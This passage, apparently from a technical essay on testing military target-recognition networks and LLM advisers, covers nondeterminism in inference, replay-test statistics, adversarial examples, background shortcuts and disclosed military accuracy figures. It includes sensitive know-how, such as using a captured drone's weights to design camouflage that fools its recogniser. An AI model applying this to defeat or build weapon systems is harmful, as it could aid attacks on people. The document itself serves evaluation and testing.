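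A mixed strategy is plausible in a real weapon, most obviously in evasive manoeuvres, and switching it off in combat would defeat its purpose. Engineers can make it repeat the same choices in a test by giving the random-number generator the same starting number each time. The designers can also foresee much of its behaviour, because they know both routes and the odds and can examine both beforehand.

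Dropout is another source of chance from training. Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, explain that it sets randomly chosen intermediate values to zero during training, which helps keep the network from fitting its training examples too closely. Software normally turns dropout off afterwards, but developers who use Monte Carlo dropout leave it on. The paper's sample code runs the network 100 times per image, which would mean 3,000 runs a second for a camera delivering 30 frames a second. The runs can happen in parallel, but Weiss and Tonella point out that a small computer may not have room for that.

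So a cheap drone is unlikely to use dropout in operation. A designer who wanted a weapon to hold fire when its recogniser's output was uncertain might have reason to use dropout this way, but could instead use a deep ensemble, which is several networks trained from different random starting weights. Disagreement among the networks serves the same purpose as disagreement among dropout runs, and an ensemble draws no random numbers after training.

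Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The software divides the network's raw scores by a number called the temperature, applies softmax, and draws a token at random according to the resulting probabilities. With the raw scores of 3, 0.5 and −0.5 from the earlier softmax example, the top option has a probability of 90% at a temperature of 1, 68% at 2, and 99% at 0.5. At a temperature of 0, the software takes the token with the highest score. Large language models need far more memory than most target recognisers, so they are more likely to run on a headquarters computer than inside a small drone.

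Some of a weapon's software outside its neural networks may draw random numbers. For example, some trackers are particle filters, which represent the target's possible positions as several hundred guesses and shift each guess slightly at random between frames. Giving the random number generator a fixed starting number makes such a tracker repeat its results, but the resulting sequence of draws is no more correct than any other.

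### Rounding and the order of arithmetic

Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately. In double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. If the software reports a target whenever a score exceeds 0.6, it will report one with the first order of addition but not with the second. Each order gives the same result every time, so no chance is involved unless something makes the order vary.

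When a computer rounds after each step, the total can depend on the order in which it adds the numbers. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) illustrates this cause of deviations with a toy computer that keeps only one significant digit. If it calculates 7 + 4 − 5 from left to right, it rounds 11 to 10, subtracts 5 and gets 5, but if it starts with 4 − 5 = −1 and then adds 7, it gets 6. The effect grows with the length of the sum and the spread of the numbers in it. In an experiment reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025), adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 shuffled orders gave 102 different totals, although the exact total was zero. One output of a network layer can be a sum of thousands of products, and networks usually work in single precision or less,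 which keeps at most seven significant digits.

Thread timing is the best-known reason for the order to vary. A GPU may split a long sum among many cores. If each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order depends on which core finishes first. Thinking Machines argues that this explanation is much overused. Modern libraries mostly combine the partial sums in a fixed order, and in one test, multiplying the same two large matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gave identical results every time.

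Some less common operations are exceptions. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) measured a network that processes graphs (sets of linked points) and found that inference on a GPU added noticeably to the variation, though training added more. A deterministic version took about 1.8 times as long to run. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes an operation that puts values back into a larger grid. When two values were meant for the same cell, an Nvidia chip always gave the same output, but AMD hardware gave three different outputs over 10,000 runs. An ordinary image recogniser probably contains no such operations, and engineers can check by listing the ones it uses. The main machine-learning libraries have a deterministic mode that avoids many of these operations but runs somewhat slower.

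### Automatic choice of routines

Libraries often have several routines for the same network layer. Their results would be identical in exact arithmetic, but the routines round at different points. Schlögl and colleagues ran fixed image classifiers on 64 computer set-ups with CPUs and 11 with GPUs. They saw no randomness on the CPUs, although different models of CPU often gave slightly different outputs. On the GPUs, 39 of 99 outputs varied from one run to another.

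Schlögl and colleagues traced the variation to a speed test at the start of each session. The software timed every available routine once, on random data, and kept the fastest. A brief delay elsewhere in the computer could therefore change which routine it chose. On one Nvidia P100, 33 fresh starts produced six different sequences of routines and four outputs. The variation disappeared once the researchers controlled for the causes they had found, which ruled out thread timing as a cause in their tests.

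A drone with software like this would make its choice when it was switched on and then behave deterministically for the rest of the flight. But two drones with identical weights could make different choices, and so could the same drone on two different days.

TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running trained networks on its own GPUs, chooses its routines in advance. Nvidia's *How TensorRT Works* explains that a builder times the routines and saves the fastest in a file called an engine. The same engine, given the same input in the same runtime environment, produces the same output, with two listed exceptions. These are layers that generate random numbers and layers that write values to listed positions, where the value stored is arbitrary if the list names a position twice. According to Nvidia's *Precision Control*, two builds of the same network will typically not give bit-identical results,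 but engineers can force the builder to use particular routines.

A manufacturer can remove the problem simply by building one engine, testing it, and copying that file to every drone with the same hardware. If each drone builds its own engine, tests of one engine do not fully cover the others. No public source seems to establish whether the V2U or the Molniya uses TensorRT.

### Batching

Computers that serve many users process requests in batches, and the best routine for a batch of one may differ from the best one for a batch of thirty. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) tested Nvidia's standard matrix library at twelve batch sizes on three types of GPU. The first item in the batch got a different result than it did alone at eleven of the twelve sizes, and the twelfth was probably the batch of one.

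Thinking Machines identifies routines whose order of addition depends on the batch size as the main reason language models vary even at a temperature of 0. The lab asked the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. They began to differ at the 103rd, where 992 texts continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". After the lab switched to routines whose order of addition does not depend on the batch size, all 1,000 texts were the same. The new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, they raised the time to answer 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42, even after one routine was improved.

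This server is deterministic by the definition used here, because the same set of requests always produces the same answers. The answers look random to a single user because that user cannot see the other requests. The server's load is part of the complete input, so anyone who leaves it out will report randomness.

Batching may not be the whole explanation. *BlockLock* (2026) found that a language model's outputs varied even when it received the same request repeatedly, one at a time, at a temperature of 0 and with fixed starting numbers. After the experimenters excluded some routines, every run agreed to the last bit, but they had not established which internal step caused the variation. A network's basic calculation therefore usually repeats on a GPU, but nobody should assume that it will in a weapon without testing.

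A drone with one camera usually processes one image at a time, so its batch size never changes. Some recognisers cut out every suspicious patch in a frame and classify the patches together. The image determines the number of patches, and therefore the batch size, so the same image should still give the same answer. Results could vary by chance if the software grouped whatever images were waiting when the processor became free. Engineers can prevent this by fixing the batch size and filling the empty places with blank images.

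### Measurements on object detectors and small computers

Most of these differences are tiny, and a recogniser that gives a tank a score of 0.93 will still label it a tank if the eighth digit changes. The danger arises when the top two scores are nearly equal, because a tiny difference can then change the label. In slides for their study, Schlögl and colleagues show an image that two Intel processors labelled "Shirt" with a score of 0.50000011, while an AMD processor labelled it "Coat" with a score of 0.49999996. They report that natural images rarely cause such flips, though an attacker can search for artificial ones that do.

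Object detectors create more opportunities for near-ties. A detector typically proposes many overlapping boxes for the same object. The software then sorts them by score, keeps the top one and deletes the boxes that overlap it too much. If two boxes have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one survives. *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (Li, 2025) describes a detector that returned different final boxes on a CPU and a GPU, even though the underlying numbers differed by less than 0.00001. Sorting the boxes by a fixed rule, with position as a tie-breaker, made the results match.

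Li also compared 19 models across different kinds of processor and compiled software. At the strictest tolerance, 120 of 168 comparisons passed, and with a tolerance 1,000 times looser, only 124 did. Many more should have passed at the looser setting if fine numerical differences caused most of the failures, as Li says. The figures better fit Li's own breakdown, which attributes most failures to ordering and to operations that one system did not fully support.

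The measurements on hardware most like the computers in cheap drones come from Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*. They ran a small image classifier on four Raspberry Pi boards, including a Pi 4. When all four boards used the same type of routine, their outputs were byte-identical on 1,000 images. Changing the routine on the newest board, a Pi 5, changed all 1,000 outputs, typically from about the fifth significant digit on, but none of the labels.

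Even this difference vanished when they converted the network to 8-bit integers. A computer adds integers without rounding, so the order of addition does not matter as long as the total fits in the space available. On these boards, a 32-bit total can hold the sum of about 131,000 products of 8-bit numbers, and the largest sum in the two bigger networks they tested had 2,048. Both networks gave identical outputs on a Pi 4 and a Pi 5 for all 500 test images. Some Intel-type processors are an exception, because one of their instructions stores intermediate totals in 16 bits, which cannot hold a number above 32,767. For example, 200 × 90 + 210 × 90 is 36,900, which the processor cuts to 32,767, and the error depends on which numbers it pairs. Careful design can avoid this problem. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports a language model that gave the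 same output on an ARM and an Intel-type processor.

Many small devices already use 8-bit networks because they are faster. But converting the two bigger networks to 8-bit changed the labels on 40 of the 500 images for one and 34 for the other, while moving networks between boards changed none. Engineers who test only the original network before fielding the 8-bit version are therefore fielding a model they haven't tested.

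In a drone, the timing of the surrounding software may well matter more than rounding. A camera running at 30 frames a second produces one every 33 milliseconds. If the recogniser usually needs 30 milliseconds but sometimes needs 40, it will occasionally miss a frame, and the tracker will receive a slightly different series of images. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra recorded processor temperatures of 88 to 91 °C on the Pi 5, which made running times vary but did not affect the outputs. This is harmless on a bench, but in a drone that always takes the newest frame, a hot processor could change which frames the network gets. Designers can reduce this variation by running the recogniser on a fixed schedule with time to spare, and they can log the number of every frame it uses.

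### Running a replay test

The engineer first has to decide where to feed the recording into the software. Feeding stored pixels straight into the network tests the network alone. Feeding raw sensor data into the complete software, at the original pace, also tests the tracker, the frame timing and the rules that turn scores into actions. It makes sense to do both, because the weapon can behave differently from one run to the next even if the network always repeats its outputs.

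For the network alone, the recording should contain the exact numbers the network received, not a compressed picture. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) describes running one classifier on the same stored photographs on five phones. The phones fell into two groups with different predictions. The experimenters suspected that the phones were decoding the JPEG files differently, and the differences in predictions disappeared with PNG files, which lose no information. For the complete software, the recording also needs the time of each frame, the readings from other sensors, the tracker's memory at the start, and the starting number of every random-number generator.

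Then the engineer fixes everything that is not under test: the weights, the engine file, the software versions, the batch size, the numerical precision and the processor's power setting. Differences are easy to miss. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra at first thought they were comparing two routines on larger networks, but the software had switched to the standard routine without warning, so they were comparing it with itself. They now recommend logging the routine that actually ran. In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026), the detector repeated its outputs bit for bit, yet only 97.4% of detections matched those stored from an earlier study, below the experimenters' criterion of 99%. The mismatch arose because they had processed images in batches in one case and singly in the other, and because the stored coordinates were shifted by half a pixel. Neither cause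 is random, but a tester who had only the percentage might have concluded that the detector was.

Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra also used a single thread and discarded three warm-up runs before measuring. That suits a comparison of routines, but it could hide randomness that a weapon tester needs to find. The first round of tests should run the software as it will run in the weapon, with all its threads and including start-up.

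The number of runs needed depends on how rare a variation the engineer wants to catch. If an input gives an unusual output with probability p on each run, the chance of seeing that output at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Eight of the 1,000 Feynman texts had the less common 103rd token, so p was about 0.8%. Ten runs would have had an 8% chance of showing it, 100 runs a 55% chance, and about 370 runs a 95% chance. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) used 50 trials per test. That was plenty for the software it examined, which produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and only one in deterministic mode.

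If all n runs agree, the engineer can be 95% confident that the chance of a different output is below roughly 3/n for that input and those conditions. For 1,000 runs this is 0.3%. But 1,000 runs in one session count as a single trial of anything the software sets at start-up. Twenty restarts with 50 runs each also make 1,000 runs, but they only show, with the same confidence, that the chance of a different start-up setting is below about 14%. A good test therefore includes many restarts on several copies of the hardware, both cold and hot.

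To compare the outputs, the engineer can compute a hash of each one, a short code that will almost certainly differ if even a single bit does. If all the hashes match, no further comparison is needed. If they don't, both the size of the difference and its effect matter. Li's method checks the output numbers, then the values inside the network to find the layer where the runs first diverge, and finally the result the user cares about, such as the boxes. For a weapon, the result to compare is whether it reports a target, where it aims and what it does next. It also helps to count how many scores differ from the decision threshold by less than the size of the variation, since only those can cross it.

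After finding a difference, the engineer removes possible causes one by one, by fixing the starting numbers, processing one image at a time, using one thread, and forcing the software to use one set of routines. If the variation stops after one of these changes, that is strong evidence of its cause, and the change is often the remedy too. The same equipment is useful after an accident if the weapon recorded enough data.

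### Separating sensor noise from randomness in the model

Pointing a camera at an object and watching the label flicker can't show whether the variation comes from the camera or the network, though people often judge randomness this way. Light arrives in separate photons at irregular moments, so a pixel that collects 10,000 electrons on average will typically differ from that average by about 100, or 1%. Two pictures of a motionless lorry are therefore never quite the same, and the network receives a new input each time.

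A replay test can distinguish randomness in the software from variation in its input. Suppose an engineer records 100 frames of a lorry and replays each one 100 times. Seventy frames are labelled "lorry" on every replay, and the other thirty are labelled "tank" on every replay. The label would change from frame to frame on a live display, but the network is deterministic and the variation comes from camera noise. A better camera or averaging over several frames might steady the label, but switching the software to a deterministic mode would not.

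Statisticians divide variation in this way with the law of total variance:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

Here Y is 1 if the recogniser is right and 0 if it is wrong, X is the recorded input, and E means an average. The first term on the right measures how much the success rate differs between inputs. The second measures how much the result varies when the input stays the same, averaged over all inputs, and is zero for a deterministic system.

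In a hypothetical test, a recogniser is run many times on each of 1,000 recorded scenes. It is always right on 950 of them, always wrong on 40, and wrong half the time on the other 10. A result that is right with probability p has variance p(1 − p).

| Scenes | Number | Chance of being right | Variance on replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 950 | 1 | 0 |
| Always wrong | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
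| All | 1,000 | 0.955 | 0.0025 on average |

The overall success rate is 0.955, so the total variance is 0.955 × 0.045, or about 0.0430. The random part is 10 × 0.25 / 1,000 = 0.0025, which is about 6% of the total. The remaining 0.0405 comes from differences between the scenes.

The failure rate is 4.5%, the same as for the earlier drone that always misread the same 45 scenes, so engineers cannot tell from the rate alone whether any randomness is present. Removing the randomness would not necessarily lower the rate. Making this recogniser deterministic would make each of the 10 mixed scenes either always right or always wrong, and the failure rate would then be between 4% and 5%, depending on how many became always wrong.

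An engineer who only wants the size of the random part can run each scene just twice, if there are plenty of scenes. Two runs of a scene disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance, so half the disagreement rate gives the random part of the variance. In the example, the two runs would disagree on about half of the 10 mixed scenes, or 5 in 1,000, which gives 0.0025. Finding out which scenes are affected, or catching very rare flips, takes the larger numbers of repeats worked out above.

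To account for sensor noise, the engineer records several frames of each scene and applies the law of total variance twice. This divides the total variance into differences between scenes, differences between frames of the same scene, and differences between replays of the same frame. Only the differences between replays come from randomness in the software. The shares depend on the choice of scenes, so a test set full of distant, blurred vehicles will give a different split from one full of close-ups. The shares also don't measure how serious the errors are.

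### Language models that advise commanders

Armed forces are also trying out language models as advisers to planners and commanders. Unlike a frozen recogniser, these systems normally contain deliberate randomness. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) gave five models a fictional crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan and asked each for advice to the American president. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now far out of date, so their scores are of historical interest, but the experiment's design is still instructive.

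Researchers testing five language models at a temperature of 1 collected 20 answers to the same prompt and compared every pair. They scored each pair from 0, for identical texts, to about 1, for unrelated ones. To interpret the scores, they first tried the measure on texts they had altered deliberately. Swapping in synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging the sentences 0.17 and changing the meaning 0.37. They took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differed in substance, and all five models gave answers that differed this much. In one pair from GPT-4, which scored 0.73, one answer advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and sending no more troops for the time being, while the other proposed spending $200 million to speed up automated defences for the task force.

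The researchers then set the temperature to 0 and changed the prompt instead. They wrote two alternatives with the same meaning for each bullet point and mixed the versions to make 20 prompts. The answers were about as inconsistent as those from sampling one prompt at a temperature of 0.2, except for GPT-4, where rewording had a smaller effect. For most models, larger changes, such as a different crisis or a different role for the model, had about the same effect as a temperature of 0.6 to 0.8. According to the abstract, prompts with the same meaning can cause more inconsistency than sampling does for most of the models. The detailed results are more modest, since the larger effects came from prompts that described different situations.

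Shrivastava and colleagues left Claude out of the rewording test because its provider did not guarantee deterministic outputs at a temperature of 0, but they took one answer per prompt from the OpenAI models and assumed that chance had not affected it. The Feynman experiment gives good reason to doubt that assumption. Some of the difference between the answers to two wordings may have come from the servers, and sending each wording several times would have shown how much. The variance formula also applies here, with wordings in place of scenes.

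Even so, the experiment separates changes in the advice when a prompt is repeated from changes when it is reworded, which a staff officer would probably experience as one problem. Setting the temperature to 0, on a server whose results don't depend on the batch size, should make the adviser give the same answer to the same prompt. A colleague who words the question differently may still get different advice, and will get that advice every time they repeat their wording.

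## Testing a fixed target recogniser on new inputs

A replay test can show that a recogniser always gives the same recorded image the same label, but not how it will label an image that nobody has recorded yet. Testers can't run every possible image in advance. Even at the size of a desktop icon, 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 levels of grey, there are about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ possible images. A computer classifying a billion images a second since the Big Bang would have classified about 4 × 10²⁶ of them.

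Nearly all of these pictures look like static on an old television, and no camera would ever produce them. A list of plausible scenes is far shorter but still long. Suppose testers want 20 types of vehicle, 72 headings (one every 5 degrees), and ten settings each for camera angle, distance, light, weather, background and camouflage. That makes 1.44 billion pictures, which a recogniser running at 30 images a second would need about a year and a half to classify. Several computers could share that work, but somebody would first have to film or render all the pictures. The list would also leave out every heading between the 5-degree steps. Whether such gaps matter depends on how much the network's output can change between very similar pictures.

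### What training leaves open

Each "max" step in a recogniser, like the two in the small two-sensor network, works like a switch that is off for images on one side of a boundary and on for those on the other. Together, the boundaries divide the space of possible images into regions. If the network contains only such switches and weighted sums, its raw score within any one region is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, and the weights change when an image crosses a boundary.

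The two-sensor network has two switches and four regions. A single layer of 1,000 switches can divide the space of 64-by-64 images into as many as 2¹⁰⁰⁰ regions, or about 10³⁰¹. A million training images can lie in at most a million of them. The network still returns an answer in every other region. The training images influence that answer because all the regions share the same weights, but there are no training images in those regions to test it against.

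A recogniser can often label a new photograph correctly. However, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, found that a deep network can give the wrong label to an image almost identical to a training example. The paper also describes the usual hope that deep networks will carry a label over from familiar views of an object to very different ones. People who argued this way had assumed that almost identical images would get the same label.

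Training can also produce a network that classifies vehicles correctly from the background. If every tank in the training images stands on grass and every lorry on sand, the network can tell them apart by the colour of the ground, and its training error can be as low as if it had used the vehicles themselves.

MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, has been the main benchmark for radar target recognition for more than 25 years, and networks now label about 99% of its test images correctly. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blacked out the middle of every image, which removed the vehicle and left only a 16-pixel-wide frame of ground. A network trained on these frames still identified the type of vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. According to *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in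 SAR ATR* (2023), networks can use the brightness and texture of the ground, which happen to correlate with vehicle type in MSTAR.

A network that received only the square around the vehicle scored 98.5%, so the vehicle was enough for a high score. Since a network could also score fairly well without the vehicle, the usual 99% does not show how much a network depends on the vehicle or on the rest of the image.

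The difference matters when the ground changes. Shaya also used ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset with 40 types of civilian vehicle, and trained networks on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. The table gives their accuracy on images from those scenes that were not used in training, and on images from a factory, a town and a wood.

| Network receives | Training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
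| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Square around the vehicle | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Removing the background raised accuracy on the new scenes by 8 points, so the background was misleading the network there. But even with the background removed, accuracy still fell from 94.7% to 30.8%, which suggests that the background explains only part of the failure. The test can't measure that part exactly, because the retained square was 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle only about 45, so some ground remained.

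In Shaya's tests, a network that its makers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images seemed to depend more on the ground than the ordinary network did. The two scored about the same on whole MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR images, but with the vehicle removed, the first was 4 to 6 points more accurate. A buyer comparing them on the standard tests would not have noticed the difference.

### The early experiments

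The experiments that made these weaknesses widely known used networks that are now obsolete, but the experimental designs are still useful, and testers continue to borrow from them.

Szegedy and colleagues took an image that the network classified correctly, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network give that label. An optimisation routine used the network's weights to calculate which pixels to alter and by how much. For every image they tried, it found a barely visible change that worked. The network classified several altered photographs of different things as "ostrich". Researchers call such images adversarial examples.

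Random changes did much less harm than changes found by searching for errors. On handwritten digits, with brightness measured from 0 to 1, changes found by search averaged about 0.06 per pixel and reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise about 16 times as strong made the digits hardly readable to people, but the network still identified 51% of them correctly. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the failures lie in small "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely finds.

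The altered images also fooled some networks they weren't designed for. When the experimenters swapped altered digits between two networks of different sizes, the error rates were 6.6% and 20.3%, although stronger random noise caused no errors in either. An enemy could therefore use its own network to design camouflage patterns that might fool a drone it had never captured. If it had captured a drone with readable software, like the Molniya, it could search for patterns using that drone's own weights.

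Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, moved or enlarged 1,000 random photographs by one pixel and checked whether the label changed. They fixed the changes beforehand rather than searching for weak points, and tested six networks with four ways of making the change. When they cut a square from the photograph and moved it by one pixel, the label changed 5% to 14% of the time in the networks for which they give figures. When they shrank the photograph and placed it on a black background before making the change, the label changed 11% to 29% of the time.

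Small shifts can affect these networks, although people had expected otherwise because the networks look for the same features everywhere in the picture. Azulay and Weiss explain that the networks also discard positions to save computation. Suppose a feature detector produces the row 0, 0, 0, 9, 0, 0 and the next layer keeps every second value, starting with the second. It keeps 0, 9, 0. If the object moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes 0, 0, 0, 0, 9, 0, and the layer keeps 0, 0, 0 and loses the feature. Real features are usually spread over several pixels, so the loss is rarely so complete, but a deep network discards positions many times.

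Azulay and Weiss report that training on shifted copies of each picture teaches a network to ignore shifts, but only in pictures like those in the training set. Photographers tend to centre their subject and make it large enough to see easily, which may be why shrunken pictures caused more trouble. A vehicle seen from a distant drone is also small and may be anywhere in the frame.

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested how turning familiar objects affects recognition. They rendered detailed computer models of 30 objects, 20 of them vehicles, against a plain background. The classifier Inception-v3 labelled 83% of common views correctly. When they chose the position and rotation at random, it was right in only 3.09% of poses for the median object. Turning an object about 8 degrees from a pose it had labelled correctly could cause an error.

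The 3% figure comes from random poses, which include vehicles that are upside down, very far away or almost touching the camera, so it does not estimate how often a recogniser would fail in use. Overturned vehicles are fairly common on a battlefield, but most vehicles are upright. The errors also formed patterns, which are more useful to a tester. In 83% of the sampled poses, the classifier misidentified every one of 15 four-wheeled vehicles. Changing the lighting from bright to dark typically made a difference of only about 2 percentage points.

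### How far current vision models still fail

Newer models are much better at all of this, but not perfect. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) repeated the shift test with a more realistic movement, in which one column of pixels leaves the picture and another enters on the opposite side. A random one-pixel shift changed the label 5.5% of the time for ResNet50, an older network, and 2.4% of the time for DINOv2, a large model from Meta. But for 6.5% of images, at least one of the possible one-pixel shifts changed DINOv2's label, so someone who chose the shift could change the label more often than a random shift would. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) describes a network redesigned to handle shifts, which was more resistant to them than the standard designs it was compared with.

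Objects in unusual poses have become easier for some models to recognise. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) asked people and models to choose between two names for a rotated object, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. People with unlimited time scored 98.9%, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which also handles text, scored 97.7%. The best pure vision network scored 70.1%. The test was hard for vision networks because the experimenters had picked almost half of the rotated images for having fooled another such network. On the other rotated images, the best vision network scored 82%.

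In 2026, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*) tested six large vision models from OpenAI and Meta on images altered in nine everyday ways, including changes to compression, brightness and contrast, and found the models "generally non-robust". They measured how far each change moved the list of numbers a model uses to represent an image. These numbers can change a lot without altering the label. In Shifman and Weiss's test, moving an image by one pixel noticeably changed DINOv2's representation for about 38% of images.

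Resistance to deliberate attack still reduces accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) found that the ten most attack-resistant models on each of its benchmarks were 4.6 to 15.1 points less accurate on ordinary images than the median ordinary model.

Models that answer questions about pictures can also change their answers when the brightness changes slightly. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested up to 15 versions of each picture, each about half a stop brighter or darker than the original. At least one version changed the answer for 9.6% of the pictures with GPT-5.5 and 21.7% with Claude Opus 4.8, both since superseded, and for about half or more with two smaller open models.

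Chance could account for some of the flips in the two commercial models. Jung and colleagues repeated one complete set of runs on an open model and got exactly the same 1,040 outputs, but they mention no such check for the commercial models. If GPT-5.5 had a 0.7% chance of changing its answer each time it received the same picture, 15 tries would produce a flip for about 10% of pictures even with no change in brightness. For Claude Opus 4.8, a chance of about 1.6% would be enough to account for its flips. Sending the original picture 15 more times would have shown how much of the effect came from the change in brightness.

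Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, avoided most of this difficulty by comparing the probabilities that a model gave to each answer option, without drawing any words at random. They showed a small model about 14,000 pictures. Shifting a picture slightly sideways or vertically changed the answer 6.2% of the time, and at least one such shift changed the answer for 16.8% of pictures. Larger models were more accurate, but their answers were no more stable.

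Few of these models would fit on a cheap drone, and most of the test pictures show everyday objects and scenes, so the results don't give a failure rate for any weapon. They do show that neither size nor a vast training set has removed the problem. An armed force therefore has no good reason to assume that its smaller recogniser is free of it.

### What armed forces have disclosed

The best-known military result comes from a US Air Force test of an experimental target-recognition program, which Defense One reported in 2021 in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. According to Major General Daniel Simpson, the program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson put its accuracy with the second sensor at "maybe about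 25 percent", although the program's own confidence was 90%, and he blamed the training data.

The account does not give the number of images, the type of model, or what counted as a correct answer. At least three things changed together (the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles), so nobody outside the Air Force can tell which caused the drop. The account also leaves out whether anyone ran the same images twice, though it would be odd to blame the training data if the program's errors were merely random.

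Retellings have made the test sound more like combat. Simpson had described a test in which the sensor and angle changed, but in 2026 Military Times described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions".

The public accuracy figures for Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone and satellite imagery, are second-hand. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a Defense One report that an early version identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began. The Kyiv Independent, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven identified tanks with about 60% accuracy, and 30% in snow, compared with 84% for soldiers identifying them. The two accounts cover different tasks, so they do not show that Maven got worse. Neither explains how the testers chose the images. Maven may have been less accurate in snow because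 it was trained mostly on pictures without snow, but snow also hides vehicles from people, and the Kyiv Independent does not give the soldiers' accuracy in snow.

Public reports of newer trials tend to describe successes. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports on a Swedish drone that chose a target and bombed it, using a map that a person had drawn. A demonstration like this shows that the system can work, but it is weak evidence of reliability, because one hit in one attempt would rule out only failure rates above 95%, with 95% confidence.

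None of these accounts gives results for decoys. Shaya's radar study discloses far more. Its code and images are public, its scene-change test used 77,791 images, and each figure is an average over three separately trained networks. But it tested research networks in a laboratory, and its scene-change results are for civilian vehicles. So although the public knows a good deal about how such recognisers can fail, it knows very little about how often any particular weapon fails.

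### A test procedure

Testers start with a system that has passed a replay test and keep its weights and software the same throughout. They then choose a baseline of ordinary scenes and change one factor at a time, such as the season, the camera angle or the netting on the vehicle. If the Air Force had changed only the angle, and then only the sensor, it could have measured the effect of each.

Another of Shaya's experiments varied the angle at which the radar pointed down at the vehicles. Every network had the same number of training images, so that a network trained on more angles did not also have more data. Average accuracy was 57% when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Having more training angles made almost no difference unless one of them was closer to the test angle. At a gap of 15 degrees, accuracy ranged from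 37% to 73% depending on which angles were involved, so a tester who had tried only one pair of angles could have been badly misled.

Where possible, testers should film or render the same scene with and without the change, then count how many of the recogniser's answers go from right to wrong and how many go from wrong to right. When Wani and colleagues shifted pictures, 694 right answers became wrong and 618 wrong answers became right. The number of correct answers fell by only 76, even though at least 1,312 answers changed.

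Changing one factor at a time can miss failures caused by combinations. A recogniser may work in snow and in low sun but fail when both occur together. For eight factors with five settings each, testing one factor at a time takes 33 conditions, including the baseline, while testing every combination takes 390,625. Testers can compromise by choosing a few dozen conditions that include every pair of settings from different factors at least once.

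They also need enough different scenes. A hundred frames from one flight past one tank are nearly identical, so the recogniser will tend to get them all right or all wrong.

Sampling conditions at random, in the proportions expected in use, gives an estimate of the failure rate but is a poor way to find rare failures. If the recogniser fails in one scene in 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including such a scene. Testers should therefore also search for failures deliberately. They start from a scene that the recogniser gets right, make several small changes, keep the one that most lowers the score for the right label, and repeat until the label changes. Testers with access to the weights can calculate which direction of change to the input does the most damage, as Szegedy and colleagues did, while those with only a renderer can still try many poses, as Alcorn and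 colleagues did.

A search can show that failures exist and what they look like, but the number it finds depends on how hard the testers look. DINOv2's 2.4% and 6.5% are for shifts of the same size, but only the 2.4% estimates how often a random shift would change the label. A search may also produce scenes that could never occur, so testers should try to reproduce the worst ones with real vehicles and the weapon's own camera.

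Testers should keep some conditions secret from the developer until the final test. Setting aside random images from the same collection is not enough. In Shaya's scene test, the network scored 96.8% on new images of scenes it had seen in training, but only 22.8% on images of new scenes. A withheld condition might be a type of terrain, a season, a sensor position or a way of hiding vehicles. Once the developer has learned the result and retrained the network on that condition, testing with it no longer shows how the network handles unfamiliar conditions, and the testers need a new one.

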